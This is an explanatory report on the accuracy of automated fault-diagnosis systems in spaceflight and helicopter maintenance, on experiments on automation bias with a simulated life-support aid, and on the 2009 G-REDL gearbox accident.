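NASA later used IMS in the station's flight control room. *General Purpose Data-Driven System Monitoring for Space Operations* (Iverson, Martin and colleagues, 2012) describes four copies, one for each gyroscope, which check 13 values every second. NASA's *AMISS Certified for ISS* reports that monitoring software based on IMS, along with 15 other applications, passed the tests for use on the control room's consoles. The monitoring software gives flight controllers another source of warnings, and they still decide what to do.

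#### Impacts on the Shuttle's wings

The Shuttle data allow a more direct comparison between software and people. After debris damaged Columbia's wing and destroyed the Shuttle in 2003, NASA fitted the remaining Shuttles with 132 vibration sensors along the front of the wings. After each launch, engineers on the ground studied graphs of the readings for signs of an impact. Iverson compared their findings for one launch, STS-115, with those of IMS:

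| Engineers' rating | Events the engineers found | Of these, events IMS flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 6 | 6 |
| Probable | 23 | 18 |
| Questionable | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 31 | 26 |

IMS found 84% of the events on the engineers' list. But it flagged 334 events, and only about 8% of them were on the list. Most of the others were vibrations that shook the whole Shuttle, and NASA later developed a way to filter these out automatically.

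The engineers' list was an imperfect standard. On the launches where NASA used IMS and a related program, the software also flagged weaker signals that the engineers had not noticed in their graphs. NASA investigated them and found nothing dangerous. Every possible impact that the software or the engineers found proved harmless, so the comparison shows how often they agreed, but not which would have been better at finding real damage.

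### Advice for astronauts and flight controllers

NASA's Autonomous Mission Operations project tested diagnostic software with astronauts aboard the station. Frank (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes a seven-month trial, under way in September 2014, in which crews looked after a water quality analyser and a set of laptops without the usual help from the ground. They used the software on laptops and tablets. It monitored the equipment, could recognise 70 faults in the analyser and suggested plans, but the crew decided what to do.

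The crews managed the equipment on 22 occasions. They and the software had a combined success rate of 88% with the analyser. This figure covers the whole job, including planning, so it does not measure how often the software diagnosed faults correctly. Frank gives no success rate for the laptops because there was no reliable record of their true condition. Frank also does not say how many real faults occurred.

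Frank says crews trusted the software's recommendations and were likely to follow them, even though a mistake in the software could mislead them. But the crews generally disregarded the results from the trial's learned anomaly detector, which was based on IMS, and took no direct action on them. Perhaps they could do little with the results because the detector flagged unusual readings without suggesting a cause or remedy. Later demonstrations left the detector out. Nobody reported how often it was right, so we can't tell whether the crews were wise to ignore it.

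Frank also describes the Advanced Caution and Warning System, diagnostic software that NASA tested with data from Orion's uncrewed first test flight. The software ran on a laptop on the ground, checked about 2,500 measurements once a second and could recognise about 3,500 kinds of failure. The Orion data supplied examples of normal operation, but the test team had to construct data to show what each failure would look like.

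Flight controllers who evaluated the system thought that, with enough training, it would help them understand failures faster. Frank, Spirkovska and colleagues report in *Autonomous Mission Operations* that NASA had already tried a version in a mock-up of a deep space habitat. Unlike Livingstone 2, the system could also trace what a fault had disabled and which equipment had lost its backup, so it could help controllers work out the next worst outcome. NASA later ran it on an embedded flight computer with a model of about 5,000 faults. The Orion tests used constructed failures, so a high score would partly reflect how well the test team understood the software's model.

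### ASTERIA, and detectors since

A more recent program, MONSID, was almost tested in flight. *On Board Autonomous Health Assessment*, by Mackey, Fesq and colleagues, describes preparations to run it on ASTERIA, a small satellite operated by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. MONSID was meant to diagnose faults in the equipment that pointed the satellite. Its model represented each reaction wheel, which turns the satellite, separately from the sensor that measures the wheel's speed, so that MONSID could distinguish a faulty wheel from a faulty reading.

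NASA lost the satellite before the test could take place. *On-Board Autonomous Health Assessment* (Mackey, Nikora and Kolcio) reports that the team instead ran MONSID with planning and navigation software on a ground test bed, where the software changed its plans in response to injected faults. The team also ran MONSID on recordings from the real satellite and found several brief faults that nobody had known about, including errors in a wheel's speed readings and false detections by the camera that tracks stars.

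These faults were harmless, and the software found them after they had happened, but they are among the few real faults in this record that people had missed. The same recordings showed that the Earth's magnetic field in flight did not match the team's prediction. The satellite steered partly by using magnets to push against that field, so the engineers replaced the prediction with measurements from the satellite.

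Published results from learned fault detectors that ran on board a spacecraft in 2025 or 2026 are hard to find.

### Engine shutdown on the Shuttle

The Shuttle's Advanced Health Management System had more direct authority over a crewed spacecraft than any of the diagnostic programs. It could shut down a main engine during launch if a pump vibrated too much. It was a redline system, not diagnostic software or a learned predictor. But it came closer to prediction than the temperature redline that shut down an engine on STS-51-F, because vibration can increase before a pump breaks apart.

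#### From vibration to shutdown

Sensors measured vibration in the engine's high-pressure pumps. A damaged blade or worn bearing can throw a pump's spinning part off balance, which shakes the pump once per turn. The high-pressure fuel pump turned at about 35,000 revolutions a minute, so an imbalance would shake it roughly 583 times a second. The engine's computer could pick out vibration at that frequency and shut the engine down if that vibration exceeded a limit. Total vibration would be a poor sign of a fault, because even a healthy main engine shakes violently.

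#### The risk of a wrong shutdown

A pump that breaks apart can destroy the Shuttle, but stopping a healthy engine is also dangerous, as STS-51-F showed. As a hypothetical example, suppose a pump would fail catastrophically on one launch in 1,000 and the system would prevent 80% of these disasters, saving an average of 0.8 Shuttles per 1,000 launches. If one wrong shutdown in 20 led to the loss of the Shuttle, the system would make launches safer only if it wrongly stopped an engine on fewer than 16 launches in 1,000. If one in five did, the limit would be four in 1,000.

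The Shuttle's engines used the same software and the same type of sensor, so a shared weakness could stop two or three of them on one launch. That would be far more likely to cause the loss of the Shuttle than a single wrong shutdown.

#### Extending the authority

NASA gave the system its authority in three steps:

| Flight | Date | What the system could do |
|---|---|---|
| STS-116 | December 2006 | Monitor one engine, without being able to stop it |
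| STS-117 | June 2007 | Shut down one engine |
| STS-118 | August 2007 | Shut down any of the three engines |

The first step, known as shadow mode, let engineers see how the system behaved in a real launch without risking a wrong shutdown. In the second, a mistake could affect only one engine. These precautions were sensible, but one launch at each step could reveal only fairly common problems.

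Even the later flights add little statistical evidence. From STS-118 until its retirement in 2011, the Shuttle flew 17 times without a main engine shutting down early. If the system had a 1.6% chance of a wrong shutdown on each launch, the limit in the more favourable example above, the chance of seeing none in 17 launches would be about three in four. Even if the chance on each launch were 16%, the chance of seeing none would be about 5%. Confidence that the rate was lower would have to come mainly from firing engines on the ground, where a wrong shutdown endangers nobody.

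### What the record says about accuracy

The systems differ so much that averaging their results would be meaningless. The table lists the faults that each one met.

| System | Where it ran | Authority | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livingstone | On board Deep Space 1 | Could have repairs carried out | Injected |
| Livingstone 2 | On board Earth Observing-1 | None | Injected, and no real ones in 143 days |
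| IMS, gyroscope test | On the ground | None | One real failure, replayed |
| Station trial | With the crew on the station | Advice only | Number of real faults not reported |
| Advanced Caution and Warning System, Orion data | On the ground | Advice only | Constructed |
| MONSID | On the ground | None over the satellite | Injected, and a few minor real ones in recordings |
| Shuttle engine system | On board | Could stop an engine | No shutdowns in flight |

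The most useful figure for false alarms comes from Livingstone 2, which had two in 143 days, or about one every ten weeks. At that rate, a three-year mission to Mars would have about 15. But with so few events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one every three weeks to one every 19 months. Engineers understood the cause of both false alarms and could have corrected it, so a later version might have done better, but a system that monitored a whole crewed spacecraft would have many more opportunities to be wrong.

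The miss rate is even less certain. Livingstone 2 met no real faults during its 143 days in orbit, so the flight provides no evidence of how many it would have caught. If the one scenario out of 17 that the team did not complete counts as a miss, the software caught 94% of the injected faults. The scenarios were not a random sample, because engineers could inject only faults they had thought of. Even if they had been, the true figure could be as low as about 71%.

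Flights of the diagnostic programs have provided a rough estimate of false alarms on one small satellite and almost no data on missed faults. An engineer weighing such a program's warning against the ground's judgement could not get a likelihood ratio from these flights. None of the programs predicted when a failure would occur, so the flights also don't show how accurately a program could forecast that a part will last three days rather than ten.

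## How do people respond when an automated diagnosis may be wrong?

There is no documented case of a crew receiving a wrong diagnosis during the flights of diagnostic software, so those flights can't show how a crew would react to one. Researchers can create the situation in experiments by giving people a fault-finding aid that works well for an hour or two, then making it name the wrong fault and recording who notices.

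Most of these experiments study automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it against other evidence. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation (a commission error) or to overlook a problem because the automation gave no warning (an omission error). Nearly all the evidence in this section concerns diagnostic aids, none of which forecast failures.

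### The simulated life-support system

Several of the experiments use AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of life support in a remote space capsule. In the version Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used for *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, five subsystems control oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. Nine faults can occur in the oxygen or nitrogen supply, such as a blocked valve, a leaking valve or a defective sensor. When one occurs, an alarm lights up and an aid called AFIRA names the fault.

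The participant then orders a repair, which takes a minute. If the repair is for the wrong fault, the alarm stays red, and the participant has to control the subsystem by hand until a correct repair is finished.

Participants can check AFIRA's diagnosis before they order anything. They click to open tank levels, flow rates and graphs of past values, and each stays visible for ten seconds. Two to four readings are enough to verify most diagnoses. But participants also have to log the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to a communication signal, so every check takes attention away from those tasks. The computer records each click, so the researchers can see what a participant opened before deciding.

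### The first wrong diagnosis

In the first of their two experiments, Manzey and colleagues divided 56 engineering students into four groups of 14. The first group worked without AFIRA. In the second group, AFIRA only named the fault. In the third, it also listed the right actions, and in the fourth, it carried them out once the student approved. All the students had spent a day learning the faults and passed a test. The researchers told those with AFIRA that it was reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check its diagnoses.

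AFIRA, an automated diagnostic aid, diagnosed 18 faults correctly in a row. Students who used it got nearly 100% of these right, compared with 91% for students without it. AFIRA then misdiagnosed a fault, and 18 of the 42 students using it (43%) accepted the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students without the aid, 13 diagnosed that fault correctly, so most of the 18 would probably have found it on their own.

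Of the 18 students who followed AFIRA's wrong diagnosis, seven didn't check it, but the other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see the error. The students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who followed AFIRA spent no longer than they had when its diagnoses were correct. Manzey and colleagues suspected that some people had looked at the readings without taking them in.

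They tested this in the second experiment, with 88 students. This time they stopped the simulation immediately after the decision about the wrong diagnosis and asked the students what they had seen. Eleven had followed AFIRA:

- Six had left out at least one necessary check.
- Four had opened all the necessary readings but could not correctly report what they showed. Three of these students said that a nitrogen flow was at its standard level, as AFIRA's diagnosis implied, when it was much lower.
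- One knew that the readings contradicted AFIRA, followed it anyway, and could not clearly explain why.

These numbers are small, but they matter for a dispute between a spacecraft and the ground. If an astronaut reports checking the readings and finding that the onboard AI is right, the report may be honest but still add little independent evidence. The ground would learn more by asking what each reading was and comparing the answers with the telemetry.

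### Training with failures

The second experiment also tested whether it helps to have seen the aid fail. AFIRA gave half the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of the 44 students who had seen it fail earlier followed it (5%), compared with 9 of the 44 who had not (20%). The students who had seen a failure also checked more of the necessary readings in between (97% compared with 92%).

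The researchers had warned everyone that AFIRA could be wrong, so experiencing one failure seems to have helped more than the warning alone. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the two groups differed by only seven people.

Experience of one kind of failure doesn't necessarily help with another. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey report results from 23 engineering students who used a diagnostic aid called AFIRA. During training, AFIRA failed to report two of ten faults to some of the students. The others were only told that failures might occur. In the test that followed, AFIRA handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been told about failures, 80% overlooked this fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses. When AFIRA missed another fault soon afterwards, about a fifth of each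 group overlooked it. A single miss during the test had apparently taught the students who had only been told about failures what the others had learned in training.

AFIRA misdiagnosed the last fault. Every student had already worked through at least two misses, yet 74% followed the wrong diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. They seem to have judged the alarm and the diagnosis separately, although both came from the same aid.

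Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the opposite kind of training, in which AFIRA gave wrong diagnoses. Together, the two experiments suggest this pattern:

| Failures during training | Watching the readings when the aid is silent | Checking the aid's diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Missed faults | More | No clear change |
| Wrong diagnoses | No clear change | More |

A crew that trains with an onboard predictor should therefore experience both kinds of failure during training. A predictor can also identify the right fault but get the date wrong, and none of these experiments tested that case.

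Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) are more pessimistic about training. In their widely cited review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, they conclude that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. This is compatible with the results above if "prevent" means "eliminate", since two of the 44 students who had experienced a wrong diagnosis still followed the next one.

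The rates also vary too much to serve as a general measure of human error. In another experiment from the same laboratory, 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Across these experiments, which all used small groups and versions of one simulation, the rates ranged from 5% to 74%.

### False alarms and misses

Bahner and colleagues distinguish compliance, which is acting on a warning, from reliance, which is taking no precautions when there is no warning. False alarms should reduce compliance, and misses should reduce reliance.

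If an onboard predictor has warned about three motors that then ran for months, the crew may be slow to replace a fourth when it gives another warning. If the predictor has instead missed several failures, the crew may go back to watching the motor currents, which takes up the time the predictor was supposed to save.

The two effects may not be so separate in practice. Bahner and colleagues cite Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) in a debate about whether compliance and reliance are independent. Clegg, Vieane and Sebok note that, in studies of alerting systems, false alarms have caused more problems than misses for how people work with automation. This may be because every false alarm interrupts somebody, while a miss may go unnoticed until something breaks. This evidence concerns simple alarms, and it doesn't mean that a false alarm is worse for the spacecraft, since a missed failure could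 do far more damage.

A false alarm wastes a repair and can also weaken the response to the next warning. In the earlier motor example, a crew that acted on only half of the warnings lost half of the predictor's benefit. Designers who lower a predictor's threshold to catch more failures should therefore account for this lost benefit as well as the extra spares.

For diagnostic aids, the comparison is between wrong advice and missing advice. Clegg and colleagues warn that earlier studies did not separate the kind of error from how much people expected it. The study by Bahner and colleagues has a similar problem, because the wrong diagnosis came after two misses. But those misses should have made the students more suspicious, which makes it more striking that 74% followed the wrong diagnosis.

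### How much the aid should do

Lorenz and colleagues (2002) tested whether people stay more alert when the aid leaves them more of the work, using an earlier version of the simulation with three levels of automation. At the lowest level, the aid was a computerised guide to finding faults. At the middle level, it diagnosed the fault and recommended a recovery. At the highest level, it also carried out the recovery, subject to the operator's approval or veto.

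In 10% of the trials, the aid failed completely rather than giving a wrong diagnosis, so people had to find the fault without it. This slowed them more at the middle level of automation than at the highest, possibly because people at the highest level didn't have to carry out the recovery when the aid was working. Records of what they looked at suggest they used that time to examine the fault.

Manzey and colleagues, by contrast, found that students accepted diagnoses faster with the most automated version of AFIRA, after about 21 seconds compared with 28 for the other two versions. They were also more likely to skip the most demanding checks, which required changing a setting and seeing how the system responded. When the researchers took AFIRA away, the students who had used the most automated version showed no improvement in controlling the system by hand, while the others had improved.

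The difference in results may come from how the veto worked. In the experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, the most automated aid always waited a fixed time before acting, so people gained nothing by approving quickly. In the later experiment, one quick click started the recovery. Manzey and colleagues add that differences in time pressure and strong practice effects make the earlier results hard to interpret. If the veto explains the difference, a compulsory pause might encourage people to check the diagnosis, provided there is enough time before the failure takes effect.

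The level of automation had no clear effect on how many students followed the wrong diagnosis. The share was 43% when AFIRA only named the fault, 50% when it also listed actions, and 36% when it carried them out. But with 14 students in each group, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference.

### Is an imperfect aid worth having?

An aid that misleads people when it is wrong can still improve their decisions overall. *Automation*, a report on a research programme about decision aids, compares people who did the same tasks with and without one. On events where the aid made no mistake, they responded correctly 89% of the time with it and 84% without it.

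The first experiment by Manzey and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how often an aid can afford to be wrong. AFIRA raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points when it was right, from 91% to nearly 100%. When it was wrong, accuracy was about 36 points lower with it than without it, 57% against 93%. If p is the share of wrong diagnoses, the gains and losses balance when:

9 × (1 − p) = 36 × p

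This gives p = 20%, so the aid would improve accuracy as long as fewer than one diagnosis in five was wrong.

That calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose following a wrong diagnosis does ten times as much harm as an ordinary misdiagnosis, perhaps because the crew confidently fits its last spare to the wrong machine. The limit then falls to about 2.4%, or one diagnosis in 41. AFIRA was wrong once in 19 diagnoses, which is within the original limit but above this one. The estimate also assumes that people's behaviour stays the same, but the training results suggest that they check more after seeing the aid fail.

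### Tests in the Deep Space Habitat

NASA ran more realistic tests with astronauts and flight controllers in May and June 2012, using the Deep Space Habitat, a mock-up of a long-duration spacecraft at Johnson Space Center. Frank and colleagues report that crews of four repeatedly worked through a two-hour schedule, supported by eight flight control positions. Some runs were uneventful, while others included equipment failures or a medical emergency. The simulated communication delay between the crew and the ground ranged from 1.2 to 300 seconds.

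In the first set of runs, the teams used tools like those on the space station. In the second, they also had text messages, electronic procedures that both sides could follow, and the Advanced Caution and Warning System, diagnostic software that NASA later tested with data from Orion's first flight.

Workload generally rose with the delay, and the new tools reduced it. When the delay increased from 50 to 300 seconds, crews reported a higher workload without the tools but the same or a lower one with them. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since the runs without the tools came first. The tools were also tested together, and the text messages alone could have helped a good deal, because a crew that mishears a spoken message may not think it worth asking for a repeat when the delay is long.

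*A system for fault management and fault consequences analysis* (Colombano, Spirkovska and colleagues) describes the diagnostic software in more detail. The test team simulated failures in the habitat's power system, partly because several of that system's failures look alike. Flight controllers and crew both liked the software. One controller wrote that "there was little need for us to do anything other than concur". A crew member recalled completing a procedure the software had recommended before the ground confirmed it.

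These comments are encouraging if the software is right, but they also show how an independent check can be lost. The crew and the ground were following the same diagnosis, and the ground gave its confirmation after the crew had acted, so an objection might have come just as late. Colombano and colleagues report no wrong diagnosis in these tests, so we don't know whether the controllers would have noticed one.

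In a later test, in September 2012, four people lived in the habitat for ten days. Some simulated failures cut off power to oxygen and carbon dioxide sensors, which had to be working again within ten minutes. With a delay of 300 seconds each way, asking the ground a question and getting an answer would have taken the full ten minutes.

### When the machine and a remote expert disagree

None of these experiments gave the operator conflicting advice from a machine and a remote expert. In AutoCAMS, the conflict is between the machine's diagnosis and the readings. *Crew Autonomy During Simulated Medical Event Management* (Yule, Robertson and colleagues, 2023) studied crews in simulated medical emergencies with and without support from a flight surgeon on the ground. That design can test the value of a remote expert, but not how a crew chooses between the expert and a machine.

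The AutoCAMS results do suggest one way to make the ground's opinion more useful, which is for controllers to reach their own diagnosis before they see the onboard one. Suppose 5% of the onboard diagnoses are wrong, and compare two controllers:

- The first works without seeing the onboard diagnosis and performs like the students without AFIRA. This controller agrees with about 91% of the correct diagnoses and at most 7% of the wrong ones.
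- The second sees the onboard diagnosis first and performs like the students with AFIRA, agreeing with nearly all the correct diagnoses and 43% of the wrong ones.

The chance that the onboard diagnosis is wrong falls from 5% to about 0.4% if the first controller agrees with it, but only to about 2% if the second controller agrees instead.

The drawback of working separately is that it creates more disputes. The first controller would disagree with about 13 diagnoses in 100, and the onboard diagnosis would be right in about two-thirds of these cases. The second would disagree with only about three in 100, all of them wrong. Separate diagnoses are therefore most useful when a mistake would be serious and there is time to settle the argument. (These rates come from students, and experienced controllers might do much better.)

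An experiment on disagreement between the onboard AI and the ground would need to vary which side is right, how long the ground takes to answer, and whether the expert has the same data as the AI. It should also use realistic problems. *Extreme Problem Solving II*, by Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, lists four features that make real anomalies hard: imperfect information, hidden causes, time pressure and limited resources.

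Parisi and colleagues' main example is a cooling failure on the space station in December 2013. A pump shut down because its loop had become too cold. Controllers commanded a valve to stop sending fluid through the cold part of the system, but the valve had jammed, and half an hour after the shutdown the loop was still colder than expected. On a trip to Mars, according to Parisi and colleagues, the crew would have to interpret more than 30 alarms in the first half hour of such a failure. If they assumed that the valve had obeyed its command, they might think the loop was safe when it was cold enough to freeze a heat exchanger and cause an ammonia leak. The records that helped engineers understand the valve existed only on the ground.

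### Explanations and displayed uncertainty

An aid might be easier to check if it showed the reasons for its diagnosis. For learned fault detectors, engineers often use LIME and SHAP, programs that estimate how much each reading contributed to the detector's decision. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Explainable Machine Learning for Spacecraft Actuator Fault Detection*, Narayan and Martin tested both programs on a simulated spacecraft with faults in its thrusters or reaction wheels. Because they had created the faults, they knew which readings a good explanation should emphasise.

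In the three scenarios, SHAP ranked a correct reading first in 32% to 49% of cases, and LIME in 27% to 45%. In the hardest scenario, SHAP put a correct reading among its top three 64% of the time, and LIME 60%. The explanations were generally less accurate when the fault was subtle or the detector performed poorly, which is probably when a crew would need the most help.

Narayan and Martin asked for explanations only when the detector had correctly reported a fault, so their results can't show whether explanations of false alarms differ from those of true alarms. A crew in a dispute with the ground would want to know this. Narayan and Martin also tested the explanations without human users.

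Software can also show when it is unsure. The software in the Deep Space Habitat labelled a part's failure as "confirmed" or "possible". If several faults could explain the readings, it listed them all and prompted the operator for an observation that would help distinguish them. This gives people a specific reason to look at the equipment. The published tests did not measure how much this feature contributed.

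Better displays can help even without an automated diagnosis. *Fault management during dynamic spacecraft flight* reports a simulation in which airline pilots dealt with Space Shuttle malfunctions. Redesigned displays that more closely matched how crews think about the Shuttle's systems reduced both omission and commission errors.

The experiments with AFIRA and in the Deep Space Habitat predate today's language models. A language model could give a fluent justification for a wrong diagnosis, and people might then look less closely at the readings that contradict it. The model could also point them to the one reading that reveals the mistake. To find out which happens, researchers should test what people remember of the readings, as Manzey and colleagues did, and not just ask whether they found the explanation helpful.

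### From students to astronauts

Astronauts have far more training than the students in these experiments, and their own lives depend on the result, but expertise does not seem to remove the problem. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals. Manzey and colleagues describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots used an aid that indicated whether ice was forming on the wings or the tail. The pilots made better decisions when the aid was right, but when it was wrong they did worse than with no aid, even though they could feel the aircraft moving in ways that contradicted it. The effect was stronger when the aid also recommended a response.

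A long mission could make a crew more or less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. The students worked with AFIRA for a few hours, while a Mars crew might use an onboard predictor for a year before its first serious mistake. Manzey and colleagues accept that a laboratory can't reproduce effects that develop over months. Their results don't show people becoming steadily more careless. Among students who had never seen AFIRA fail, six of 22 followed a wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20. That difference could easily be chance, and 20 diagnoses are very few compared with the number a crew might see on a long mission.

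The laboratory task is probably too easy in one respect. The readings always clearly contradicted AFIRA's wrong diagnosis, and the students knew all nine possible faults. A forecast is harder to check because even a careful look at current readings may not show when a part will fail.

#### Trust as a measure

Researchers often ask people how much they trust an aid, but the answers poorly predict whether those people will catch its mistakes. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students' trust fell sharply after an early wrong diagnosis and took about 20 correct ones to recover, but their checking stayed at a high level throughout. A survey at that point might have wrongly suggested that the students had become complacent.

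How thoroughly people checked earlier diagnoses is a better sign of whether they will catch a wrong one, but it isn't dependable. In the study by Bahner and colleagues, students who caught the wrong diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. But in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the two groups had checked about equally. Instructors who want to know whether a crew would catch a wrong diagnosis would do better to plant one in a simulation than to rely on a questionnaire or a record of past checks.

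## What does aviation show about believing automated warnings?

In aviation, people have died after wrong decisions about whether to believe an automated warning, whereas such mistakes harm nobody in laboratory studies of automated diagnosis. Accident investigators have reconstructed some of the aviation decisions minute by minute. Helicopter maintenance is the closest parallel to a dispute between a spacecraft's onboard AI and the ground, because sensors on the aircraft raise the warning and engineers elsewhere decide whether to believe it, often days before anything breaks. Conflicts in flight are better known but less similar.

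Most of this evidence concerns simple alarms and fixed limits. One program in this section learned what normal vibration looks like, but none of the monitoring systems estimated a part's remaining useful life.

### From vibration to a warning

A helicopter's main gearbox turns the fast rotation of the engines into the slow rotation of the rotor, and it has no backup. Since 1999, the UK has required helicopters with more than nine passenger seats to have vibration monitoring equipment, called a health and usage monitoring system (HUMS). In *Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma*, Jarvis and Sleight (2011), inspectors at the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), describe how HUMS worked on one helicopter.

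Eighteen vibration sensors sat on the engines, gearboxes and airframe. An onboard computer calculated each shaft's speed and averaged the signal over many turns, so that vibration in step with the shaft stood out from the noise. It then reduced the signal to numbers called condition indicators, which show how strong the vibration is or whether it has a pattern typical of a fault. After landing, usually once a day, staff loaded the data into a computer on the ground.

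That computer compared some of the indicators with two thresholds. Exceeding the amber threshold required a check of related indicators, and exceeding the red threshold required an immediate investigation of the part. The thresholds were based on statistics from the whole fleet and from individual helicopters. The pilots saw none of this in flight.

Only about 19% of the indicators had a threshold, and none of those were for bearings. Bearings are hard to monitor because their vibration is faint and fades with distance. It also isn't synchronised with the shaft's rotation, so averaging doesn't help. According to the system's training notes, a sensor more than one bearing diameter away was less likely to pick up anything useful.

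Gearbox oil provides separate evidence. As a bearing wears out, its surface may shed flakes of metal into the oil, a process called spalling. A magnetic plug called a chip detector catches some of them. If a particle at least 2.3 millimetres long bridges two contacts on the plug for 15 seconds, the health and usage monitoring system (HUMS) records a warning.

### How often the warnings are right

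According to Aerossurance's *EASA & FAA HUMS / VHM Developments*, a draft guide for European and US rules defines an "alert" as any vibration indication that needs investigation, and an "alarm" as an alert that did need a repair. Most people would call the other alerts false alarms.

It is hard to find out which repairs were necessary. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority paid for a trial of a learned anomaly detector on helicopter vibration data and described the trial in *Intelligent Management of Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring Data* (2012). GE Aviation, which developed the detector, reported that it outperformed the usual thresholds. But Jarvis and Sleight quote GE's admission that, in two trial periods, it could not get a workshop report on any gearbox that operators had removed because of odd vibration or metal in the oil. Without those reports, nobody could tell whether a warning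 was correct or had led an operator to remove a sound gearbox.

*Health Monitoring Survey of Bell 412EP Transmissions* (2016) used 20 helicopters, 12 with confirmed faults and eight with no known fault, to estimate how often thresholds on condition indicators gave false alarms or missed faults. However, those indicators had originally detected all 12 faults. Such a sample can show whether a threshold is too high or too low, but it excludes any fault that never affected the indicators, so it probably makes misses look rarer than they are.

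Eurocopter, the maker of the Super Puma helicopter, reviewed the vibration data for every known case of spalling in the gearbox's planet gears (small gears that circle a central one). It found no change in vibration in any of them. Metal in the oil had revealed every case. The same vibration monitoring system worked well on the bearings of the tail rotor's drive shaft, which had sensors close by. A single accuracy figure for the whole system would have hidden this difference, even though a missed fault in the planet gears could be fatal.

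Figures from 2025 or 2026 for airline and military fleets are hard to find outside vendors' claims. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2022 that the armed services had made limited progress with predictive maintenance after two decades of trying, and did not consistently measure its results.

### The G-REDL accident

On 1 April 2009, the Super Puma helicopter G-REDL was flying from a North Sea oil platform to Aberdeen when its main gearbox broke apart. Two and a half seconds after the co-pilot radioed that the helicopter was serviceable, the crew got a warning of low oil pressure. The rotor came off about 20 seconds later, and all 16 people on board died. A fatigue crack had split one of the eight planet gears in the gearbox's upper stage.

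#### A suspicious warning

The first signs came on 24 March, when HUMS recorded 667 warnings from the chip detector beside the planet gears. Nobody saw them because the data card had not shut down properly after the flight. When that happened, the ground computer loaded the data but left the alerts off its summary screens. Staff could have found the warnings by searching the menus, but they had no reason to look.

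The next morning's data produced an alert, but G-REDL had already left on another flight. When it came back, engineers checked every chip detector in the gearbox and found no metal. Another download then showed 94 more warnings. An engineer took the detector out again and found a particle about 2.9 millimetres long. He did not consider it unusual. The operator, Bond Offshore Helicopters, had replaced the rotor head on 1 March, and that job had left particles behind on other helicopters.

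Many of the warnings came 15 to 16 seconds apart, as if a particle had bridged the contacts for exactly 15 seconds, moved away for half a second and returned, hundreds of times. Jarvis and Sleight thought this unlikely. They also considered a fault in the recording system, but that didn't fit all the facts either, and they never established the cause.

An engineer who had noticed the pattern could reasonably have blamed the detector. *Alerts and Cues on the Flight Deck*, a NASA study of airliners (Berman, Kochan and colleagues, 2017), distinguishes a false alert, which is caused by a malfunction of the alerting system, from a false positive, which is an alert given when the condition it warns of is absent. G-REDL's warnings may have been false alerts, but they were not false positives, because the gear was failing.

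#### What the manufacturer heard

While looking at the data, Bond's engineers also noticed an abnormal vibration trend on a different gear in the same gearbox. Together with the chip warnings and the particle, this trend made them think the problem was complicated, so they telephoned Eurocopter's HUMS specialists in France.

The two sides later remembered the conversation differently. Eurocopter said its specialist had understood that the particles came from the main part of the gearbox, below the planet gears. He passed this on by word of mouth to a colleague who knew the gearbox's mechanics. Bond had used the standard form for such queries that same day for another helicopter, but nobody filled one in for G-REDL. Eurocopter had no direct link to Bond's computer, so it could not see the data itself.

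Eurocopter emailed its advice at 5:23 p.m. It told Bond which work card to use to classify the particle and which nut to check, and said there was "no need to ground the aircraft" if nothing abnormal turned up. Eurocopter assumed that Bond had already followed the maintenance manual, while Bond's engineers assumed that the email listed everything they had to do. For a particle found in that place, the manual also required engineers to open the planet gear module and look for more metal on a ring of magnets inside, but nobody did this.

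The work card described the possible kinds of particle in words, without pictures. The engineers mistook a piece of the failing gear for a flake of silver or cadmium plating, which the card listed as unimportant. Bond, which had been arranging to replace the whole gearbox with one from another helicopter, then cancelled the swap.

The odd vibration trend turned out to be an error in the ground computer. Jarvis and Sleight think that if the particle had been the only sign, Bond's engineers would probably have followed the manual without calling anyone. If so, a false alarm about a healthy gear led them away from the check most likely to reveal the bad one. (Jarvis and Sleight say only that the magnets might have held more particles.)

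Eurocopter's advice was reasonable for the problem it thought it had, so this was not simply a case of experts overruling a machine. The conflict between the warning and the experts' advice would have been easier to see if either side had recorded where the particle was found.

#### Reassurance that proved nothing

For the next 31 flying hours, Bond's engineers checked the chip detectors every time G-REDL returned to Aberdeen. They found no more metal, HUMS recorded no more chip warnings, and the vibration data looked normal. The gearbox failed on the day this 31-hour period ended.

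After the accident, the AAIB had GE Aviation run its learned anomaly detector on G-REDL's recorded data. It found nothing wrong with the planet gears, whose readings were well within the fleet's normal range. Better software would not have helped, because the fault did not show in the data the detector used. One vibration sensor covered both stages of planet gears. The software also used the wrong speed ratios for some of the bearing calculations, which made those results meaningless.

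Normal vibration was therefore about as likely with a failing gear as with a healthy one, and it should not have changed anyone's mind.

The clean chip detector was slightly better evidence, but only part of the oil flowed past it, and the ring of magnets held back particles that might have reached the other detector lower down. Suppose a failing gear had a 40% chance of leaving another visible particle within 31 hours, and a healthy gear had no chance of leaving one. If the chance of a serious fault was 30% after the first particle, the clean checks would have lowered it only to about 20%.

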